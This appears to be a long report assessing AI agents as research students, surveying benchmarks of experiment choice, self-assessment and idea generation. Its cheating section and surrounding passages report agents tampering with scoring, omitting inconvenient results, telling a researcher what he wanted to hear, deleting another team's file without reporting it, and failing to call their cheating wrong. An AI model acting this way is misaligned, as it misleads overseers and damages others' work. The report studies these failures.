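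Few projects have a test like this for everything that matters. A calculation can be right to 30 digits and still not be worth publishing, and Claude remained poor at judging this. Schwartz (2026) had Claude look for uses of the toolkit outside physics, and reports in *Claude-shaped science* that the connections it found were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Zinner (2026) retells one such case in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*. Claude used the toolkit on an equation from 2005 that ecologists had never managed to solve at scale, and calculated that the mix of tree species in a Panamanian forest changes 4.5 times faster than chance alone would allow. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the technical feat but expected many ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already believed that chance alone couldn't explain the changes. He suggested subtracting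 the prediction from the data and studying what was left.

Schwartz can judge for himself when Claude calls a result in his own field fantastic, and often the result isn't. The manuscript on the ecology model was one of 36, in 18 fields, that he was still exploring and verifying in October.

### Results over many projects

The physicists chose their own problems and reported their own experiences, so we can't calculate a failure rate from their accounts. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closer to providing one. The researchers took five machine-learning papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent had to invent its own method, run the experiments on a single graphics processor in at most a day, and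 try to beat the older methods.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 per cent, and in that run it also beat the human researchers' own solution. A report of only the best run on each task would show the agent beating the older methods on one task in five, rather than in one run in 15. Taking the best run is defensible here because the scoring program can identify it.

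Poor self-checking can't be the main reason for these failures, since the agent could run the scoring program at any time and see that it was losing. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame impatience, poor time management, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, trouble running experiments in parallel, and the limited context window. Progress levelled off after about nine hours. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their occasional successes and their usual performance. All of these models are now old.

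*ARE-bench*, published in November 2026, tests newer models on work closer to a student's ordinary week. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected researchers' sessions with agents and cut each one off at a real request, such as repairing a failed experiment or adding a table to a paper. The agent gets that request, a summary of the earlier instructions still in force, and the researcher's folder exactly as it was, including abandoned drafts and misleading file names. The 75 tasks have 1,173 yes-or-no requirements in total, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement for that task.

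GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9 per cent. The other five models stayed below 40 per cent. Passing a task means meeting every requirement, which is a severe rule, and a student who met 19 out of 20 would also fail. The average task has between 15 and 16 requirements, so a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of meeting each one would pass only about 63 per cent of the tasks.

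Three of the weaker models often missed requirements that came from earlier decisions and from files in the folder. Each passed about 69 per cent of tasks when Lin and colleagues counted only the requirements of the request itself and of general good practice. When the requirements from earlier decisions and files were added, the three passed 40.0, 31.6 and 28.4 per cent. In one task, the agent had to repair a training program that had crashed. Two attempts got it running again, but one of them changed how the program handled coordinates and measured its errors, contrary to the paper that the project was following. The researcher would have had a working program for a different method. This error resembles copying a factorization formula from the wrong system and is just as easy to miss.

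### Do agents know when they have failed?

A supervisor could tolerate many of these failures if the agent flagged its doubtful results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success on programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

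They also tested models in a simulated business, where a model received nine job offers in a row and, for each job it accepted, earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their losses to turn down more jobs, which greatly increased their profits, though they got hardly any better at telling which jobs they could do. Many other models kept accepting too many jobs.

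In a third experiment, the models revised their estimates after every step of a longer task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked a similar question about finished work. They gave three models 100 substantial programming tasks, then had a second copy of each model review each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct. To test whether good solutions got higher estimates than bad ones, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

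| Model | Actual success | Estimated success after review | Telling good from bad: before the attempt | After review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers, who saw the solution, did slightly worse than a copy of the model that saw only the task description and the existing code. With 100 tasks, these differences may be due to chance, but they were in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

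Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85 per cent chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25 per cent, because it correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart.

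The study also casts some doubt on Schwartz's habit of trusting agreement among three models. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared forecasts were correct. Forecasting success is a different task from checking an integral, but in both cases agreement among models is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes.

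### How often agents cheat

Leaving out the inconvenient variations was worse than overconfidence, and safety researchers now measure this kind of behaviour directly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

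Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or doing something off limits. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Claude's treatment of the uncertainty band would probably count as the second kind of cheating.

These are not research tasks, so the rates can't be carried over to a physics project. They do show that the choice of model matters a lot, and that a low risk per run can add up to a high one over months of work. If each of Schwartz's 102 tasks carried an independent 0.8 per cent risk of cheating, the chance of at least one instance would be $1-0.992^{102}$, or about 56 per cent. At 4.1 per cent per task, it would be nearly 99 per cent.

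A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that the work is right. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 4% of runs on Gray Swan's test but failed more than 40% of the tasks in ARE-bench. The tasks differ, but the gap is so wide that most of the ARE-bench failures are probably honest mistakes, like the copied formula.

Asking the agent about its work afterwards is a weak safeguard. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that all five leading models it tested for hacking skills had cheated. It used a language model to look for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because some cases will have escaped notice. When the testers asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Schwartz's standard question, whether Claude had honestly checked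 everything, depends on a more reliable answer than the testers got.

### Ability, care, or the wish to please

Schwartz thought Claude was eager to please. If he pressed it to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, justified or not, and the adjusted plots looked exactly as he had hoped. Training may well encourage this, since developers reward models for results that look successful. But eagerness to please can't explain all the overconfidence. In the simulated business of Barkan and colleagues, nobody wanted the models to accept jobs they couldn't do, and the models lost money on their mistakes. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, which suggests that the estimates themselves were wrong and that the models weren't merely flattering anyone.

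Claude could repair nearly everything once Schwartz had pointed to it, which suggests that its errors came from carelessness. It derived the correct jet calculation after a two-sentence prompt, and a person who did that would seem to have been capable of it all along. If carelessness were the cause, firm instructions should help a great deal. Schwartz put a standing rule in Claude's configuration file that it must either show a calculation or say "I don't know", and found that such rules helped a little, but not enough. The bug-hunting reviewers had equally firm instructions, and the best of them still scored only 0.64.

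So much of the problem is probably a lack of ability. Fixing a fault that somebody has found is much easier than suspecting it in the first place, and Schwartz, who has spent a career on such calculations, needed hours to find the worst one. Three models tried and failed to fix the stray logarithm, which makes that error even harder to attribute to carelessness or flattery.

The purely technical weaknesses have shrunk the most. The calculations of September and November were far beyond what Schwartz could get from Opus 4.5. Cheating has become rare in the best models, but not in all new ones. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, also released in November, cheated in 18.6 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. It is harder to say whether overconfidence has shrunk, because both studies of it used models that have since been replaced. Distler's "I don't know" is encouraging, but it is only one reply. Most of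 the models in ARE-bench still had a serious weakness in keeping to what a project had already settled.

Knowing when to stop is also still a problem. Zinner reports that while working on BootLoops, Schwartz found Claude's estimates of how long a calculation would take unreliable. Schwartz gradually developed his own sense of when to let it continue and when to make it look for a better method.

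## Do models choose and interpret experiments as well as expert researchers?

Much of the work in experimental machine learning is also deciding when to persist with a method and when to drop it, as every attempt takes hours on an expensive chip. *TasteVal*, a benchmark Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, tests how well models make these decisions when someone else writes the code. The best model outperformed the best human experts, which is surprising given the many accounts of models checking carelessly.

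### Separating the decisions from the code

A student with poor results may have chosen bad experiments or written bad programs, and the results alone won't show which. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to do next. The Coder writes the programs, runs them and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. It isn't allowed to interpret results or suggest next steps. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of guessing.

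The benchmark's eight tasks are all unpublished, so they can't have been in any model's training data. They include choosing training data for language models, training and fine-tuning models, predicting people's preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. In the one published example, which the benchmark doesn't use, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, and the Coder trains a small language model on them. The score depends on how well that model predicts text in each language, with every language weighted equally.

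The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the model would have to train on all the Zulu text between four and five times. A Researcher might give Zulu a smaller share, or remove its spam and cookie notices and repeat the rest more often. Nobody can work out the best choice without running trials, and each trial uses some of the budget.

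Each run can use a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, for 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours of starting. Only one experiment can run at a time. The Researcher can check its progress by seeing its score on a validation set, but the final result comes from separate test data. Each model made six attempts at each task. The 24 experts worked within the same limits and with the same Coder.

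### Two ways of keeping score

Two runs rarely end with the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores, $s$, and compare how long each run took to get that far. The compute multiplier is

$$M=\frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{hours the model needed to reach } s}.$$

Suppose an expert needs all 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. The multiplier is $40/20=2$. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is $10/40=0.25$. The overall result is the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1.

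The performance multiplier is the model's final score, however long it takes to reach, on a scale where a deliberately poor solution is 0 and the expert's final score is 1. If the model in the first example kept improving after hour 20 and finished at 1.5, its performance multiplier would be 1.5 and its compute multiplier would still be 2.

Measuring taste in hours makes sense for a laboratory short of chips. *TasteVal*'s predecessor, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), argues that models with good taste get more insight from the same computing power because they pick the right experiments.

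| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
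| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 85 |

The intervals show how much each figure might change with a different sample of tasks and runs. Opus 5.5's interval for the compute multiplier is entirely above 1, so its lead over the experts is probably real, but it could be anything from slight to more than fourfold. The next three models also did better than the experts, but their intervals extend well below 1. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. Its multiplier is 2.25 when everyone is scored on the other seven.

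The figure of 2.30 also involves a conversion. The compute multiplier can't measure how far a model surpasses the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against Opus 5.0. They then converted the results into expert units using models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. They are more confident in the trend than in any particular model's multiplier.

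The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), which would be a sixteenfold increase in a year. But the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration.

The two measures can differ this much because progress slows during a run. If an expert's last 20 hours add only a little to the score, a model that is slightly better throughout will pass the expert's final score long before hour 40. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to match their final score, but finished only 14 per cent ahead of them. The 14 per cent is the more useful figure for a supervisor who has a chip for a week and wants the best result by the end of it.

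When Jaffe and Sherburn put the fast trend into an existing model of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the parts of taste they didn't test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

Models are also far cheaper. The average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while the average expert run cost $9,123, including the expert's pay at $119 an hour. Students cost less, but even at a quarter of that hourly rate, the median expert's 67 hours of work would cost about $2,000.

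Cheating doesn't explain the high scores. An auditing model searched every run for rule-breaking, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked whatever it flagged. They found no violations in the final submissions of the four models that beat the experts. These models also made better use of the later hours than earlier models did. Scores still improved after hour 30 in 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

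### Telling an improvement from noise

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same method scores differently with different seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) compares this seed noise to a noise floor, the level a signal must exceed to be detected. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the same training update scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds, and an earlier result of 0 out of 14 turned out to come from one unlucky seed.

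Suppose a researcher tries five changes that have no effect, runs each once, and compares them with a single run of the original. All six runs effectively use the same method, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the chance that at least one useless change beats the original is five in six. The opposite mistake is also common. If the noise follows a bell curve, a real improvement half the size of the noise's standard deviation will look like a setback in about 36 per cent of single comparisons. Averaging eight runs of each version reduces that to about 16 per cent.

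The strongest experts in *TasteVal* used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when it found a bug. The humans usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per run.

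Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant. They base this on transcripts they read rather than on a count, and they describe Fable 5.1, not the higher-scoring Opus 5.5. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also found that agents' studies often present a single seed as if it were representative, without estimating the variation.

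Models could skip repeat runs and still win because the tasks were designed to have low-noise scoring. Repeating a run takes chip time that could go to testing another idea, and when the noise is small, a researcher loses little by trusting a single run. That would be a serious mistake in a setting where the score can be 0.00 or 0.86 depending on the seed.

The results of whole projects also vary between attempts. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 ran six scientific machine-learning projects three times each. Gains from better engineering were stable (5.8, 6.4 and 6.2 per cent on one benchmark), while gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

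Software can make up for this weakness fairly easily. The framework in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* runs the original method with several seeds before it counts any improvement by the agent, and then repeats the agent's best run with new seeds. An adviser could also just tell the model to repeat runs with different seeds, as advisers tell students.

### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to use chip time to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each one's validation score. They gave the models a description of the experiment, along with the previous experiments in the same run and their scores.

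Each prediction error was divided by the average change between successive scores earlier in the run to make the errors comparable. If the scores had been moving by 0.02 at a time and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5. Always guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an average scaled error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of noise, an estimate based on running 24 of the experiments nine more times each. The models' average error is about halfway between these two figures.

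The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, so better foresight probably explains little of the sudden rise in the compute multiplier. The comparison was only with simple rules, so it doesn't show whether experts would have predicted any better.

More time to think seems to help. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. In another version of the test, it had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Its multiplier rose to 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96), the only result besides Opus 5.5's with an interval wholly above 1. In these runs it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. So it was capable of some of the experts' good habits but didn't fully use them by default.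 But on the six tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn compared the two versions directly, the extra thinking multiplied its efficiency by 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so some or all of the gain may be due to chance.

### Good use of known methods

The winning models did not invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission adjusts the settings of an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published components in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "invented" one contains a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

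None of the experts' submissions qualified as inventions either. Of these, 20 per cent were classed as tuning, 72 per cent as composing and 8 per cent as modifying. Among the models, the weak runs mostly tuned and the better ones mostly composed. The contest therefore tested how efficiently the experts and models could choose and combine known methods. The experts came from some of the leading laboratories, so their failure to invent anything is better evidence of what works in 40 hours on one chip than of what they are capable of. The same may be true of the models.

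### When nobody supplies the score

In *TasteVal*, the Researcher can usually get a reliable score in under ten minutes. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a harder version without the validation data or the scoring program. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the score available when they worked.

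Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the final score poorly.

Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in *TasteVal*, but it did badly on questions that had no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. It had six days for each, $3,000 for model usage, and chip time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

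The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors'. They tested them on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were negative. In one project, the agent had to work out how to detect when a model for tabular data was receiving data unlike what it was built for. It tried a few signals from the model's internal workings, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the other project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

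The rules of the two studies probably account for much of the difference. A Researcher in *TasteVal* has to keep going until its budget runs out, and it can see from its score whether it is making progress. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could stop when they judged they had done enough, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers did raise many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of fixing the weak design.

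Two papers is a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. The agents were honest about their results. One ran a fair comparison with a rival method, found that it overturned the paper's main claim, and dropped the claim.

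METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness in newer models when it asked them to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In political science, though, models now write very good study designs. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders, some of them PhD candidates in the field and others language models, compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs won only 9 per cent of the time, but the graders preferred the designs of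 almost all the leading models released since January 2026 to Snyder's. The older models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, while the new ones looked for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or history separates cause from coincidence. The models were much less successful at choosing the questions.

Nobody carried out these studies. Snyder's designs had to work with existing data, and problems with a proposal can appear as soon as somebody opens the files. The agents in the two machine-learning projects also began with sensible ideas, but they went wrong when the first results were disappointing and they had to decide whether the idea was bad or the test was too small.

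### From the best expert to a good student

*TasteVal* compares a model's average run with the best of about three expert attempts, so a model exactly as good as the experts would usually score below 1. Opus 4.8, with a multiplier of 0.84, may therefore have equalled a typical expert, although the multiplier's interval extends down to 0.45.

The conditions may have suited the models better than the experts. Researchers are used to reading their own code, but here they couldn't. All the experts questioned a helper program about the Coder's progress, typically 28 times in a run. In nearly a third of the model runs, the model asked nothing, and in the rest it typically asked four questions. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as before, so working through a separate Coder doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. The experts weren't tested doing their own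 coding.

Even allowing for this, the best current models are very probably better than a good PhD student at choosing experiments when the problem is defined, results can be scored quickly and reliably, and the work fits on one chip. An adviser with a project like that should probably give it to a model and tell it to repeat the important runs. Many student projects include weeks of such work.

The evidence is much less favourable for a project in which the student must also decide what would count as success. The two rejected papers are a somewhat harsh test, because the agents had no adviser, whereas a good PhD student's adviser would have asked early on how many datasets supported the negative result. But AI reviewers did ask much the same thing, in up to ten rounds of revision on one of the papers, and the agent responded by describing the weakness more carefully.

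## Can models tell which questions are worth pursuing?

Doctoral students eventually have to come up with their own research questions. *TasteVal* doesn't test this ability because it gives everyone a fixed problem. Researchers who try to test it have to decide what counts as a right answer. The simplest way is to ask experts, who in 2024 preferred the model's questions.

### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers 300 dollars each to write up one research idea. Most were PhD students, with 12 papers each on average, so they are good stand-ins for the report's PhD student. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. For each one, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style to hide who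 had written them. Then 79 researchers scored them blind.

The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, a difference too large to be due to chance. They rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Feasibility hardly affected their overall scores, which mostly followed how exciting they found an idea.

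The researchers probably didn't offer their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. They spent five and a half hours on it, much less time than people usually take to choose a thesis topic. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and selected the best by comparing them two at a time.

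The reviewers also agreed little with one another. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Novelty is especially hard to judge, because a reviewer may not know the paper an idea came from. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts presumed plagiarism and looked for it in 50 research documents written by models. They gave 14 per cent of the documents the highest score for plagiarism and another 10 per cent the second-highest. Only four of the 50 were public proposals from the 2024 study, so the result is better evidence about model-written research in general than about the ideas that had impressed the reviewers.

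### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each participant either a researcher's idea (19 projects) or one of the agent's (24). Participants had three months, spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 researchers reviewed the code and papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

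| Average score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The researchers' ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects that difference may be due to chance. The evidence that the agent's ideas lost their initial lead is much stronger.

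Luck may explain some of the fall. The agent's ideas in this sample had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, about half a point above the average for all its ideas in the earlier study. Fresh reviewers would probably have scored them a little lower anyway, but by much less than the nearly two points they lost.

Most of the rest probably comes from the limits of what reviewers can see in a proposal. They often assumed the method would work, and several times it didn't work very well. One of the agent's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not do markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The agent's proposals also tended to include studies with native speakers or hired experts. In one case such a study was a major reason for the reviewers' excitement, but the researcher who carried out the project used automatic scoring instead. Automatic scoring replaced a human study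 in six of the agent's ideas and none of the researchers' ideas, though leaving those six out doesn't change the result.

Reviewers' scores for proposals only weakly predicted scores for the finished work. Among the agent's ideas, those that most excited reviewers as proposals even tended to excite them less once finished. This is a problem for any test that treats experts' opinions of proposals as the right answer, whether the ideas come from people or the agent. The comparison is also old, since it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

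### Five experiments from a new paper

In October 2026, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tried a much cheaper version in which current models also carried out and judged the work. Six models read seven papers on language processing, all made public since August so that hardly any follow-up work existed. Based on each paper, each model proposed five small experiments that would fit into 45 minutes on one chip, once alone and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticised and merged proposals.

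The agent set a threshold for the result of each experiment, such as a difference of five percentage points, and estimated the probability of passing it. It then ranked its five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol ran all five, including the lowest-ranked. Running them all is the best feature of the design, because in an ordinary project nobody finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown.

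One provider refused a request, which left 83 sets of five experiments, or 415 in total. Of these, 412 produced a result. Model judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new, though a follow-up to a paper that is a few weeks old can easily be new. They rated 73 of the 194, or 18 per cent of all the experiments proposed, as also non-obvious and going beyond the paper.

Most of the experiments stayed close to their source paper. Of those that ran, 66 per cent built on the paper, 24 per cent checked one of its claims, and 5 per cent pursued a direction that it only suggested. One paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models, working alone and in teams, produced eight sets of proposals from this paper, and all eight began with the same check of that argument. The check was probably sensible, but a supervisor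 would hope for more variety from eight students.

The instructions may be part of the reason the agents tried few new directions. The agents had to explain on a form how each experiment followed from the paper, and a person with 45 minutes of chip time might not try many either.

The models also differed widely. The judges called 42 of 70 experiments non-obvious and beyond the paper for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with ten of 65 for Claude Opus 5.5 and seven of 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 had the highest score in *TasteVal*, so being good at running experiments on a given problem doesn't seem to make a model adventurous in choosing problems. But the judges recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments.

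### Picking the best of their own ideas

Kanke compared each agent's first choice from its five ideas with the experiment that the judges valued most after seeing the results. The two matched in 38 per cent of sets, compared with 20 per cent expected from random picks. But the agents' first choices beat the experiments they had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

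The agents largely ranked the experiments in the order they were written. In 47 per cent of sets, their top choice was the experiment written first. The experiment written first was also usually an obvious one. In 61 per cent of sets, it appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35 per cent for the experiment written fifth. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass their own thresholds.

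Their forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke measured them with the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the agent gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents did know something about their experiments. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well. The agent's own reading of the literature and code hadn't measurably improved its forecasts.

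All these results depend on models as judges, since no human took or marked the test. To check the judges, Kanke had another model plant an error in copies of ten experiments. The judges caught eight of the errors and raised no false alarms on the originals. This is some evidence that they can judge soundness, but originality is harder to assess. Two models searched for earlier work, and one classified 387 of the 415 experiments as distinct from anything published, while the other classified only 298 that way.

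Like the agents, the judges tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so some of the agreement on first choices may reflect this shared tendency. Models can also be lenient. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can spot an unsound plan before anyone spends money on it. Kanke cites their work as evidence of a strong bias towards approval.

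### Taste or conformity?

A tester can compare models' ideas with what a whole field went on to do, instead of judging them one at a time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers from 2026. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available.

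A language model reduced each document to five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and plan), and another decided whether a proposal agreed with a paper on each part. Rarer agreement counts for more, so if a fraction $p$ of papers in an area share a part with some other paper, that part gets the weight $-\log_2 p$. For example, motivation has a weight of 1 if half of the papers share theirs with another paper, and approach has a weight of 4 if one in 16 does.

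The proposals reached 18 per cent of the human level, which measures how well the 2026 papers match one another, not how well people predicted the field. That match is only 10.5 to 13.9 per cent, depending on the area, so the proposals covered roughly 2 per cent of the papers' ideas.

There were more papers than proposals, which usually came in sets of 300, and this explains a little of the gap. When Zhong and colleagues let two models write as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose slowly and stopped rising far below the human level. The people writing in 2026 also had the advantage of being able to read papers that came out that year.

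The proposals most closely matched the papers in their problems and motivations, and much less often in their approach. For example, some models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and lose time fetching them from slower memory. A 2026 paper trained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal tackled the same problem without changing the model, by predicting which experts it would need and fetching them early.

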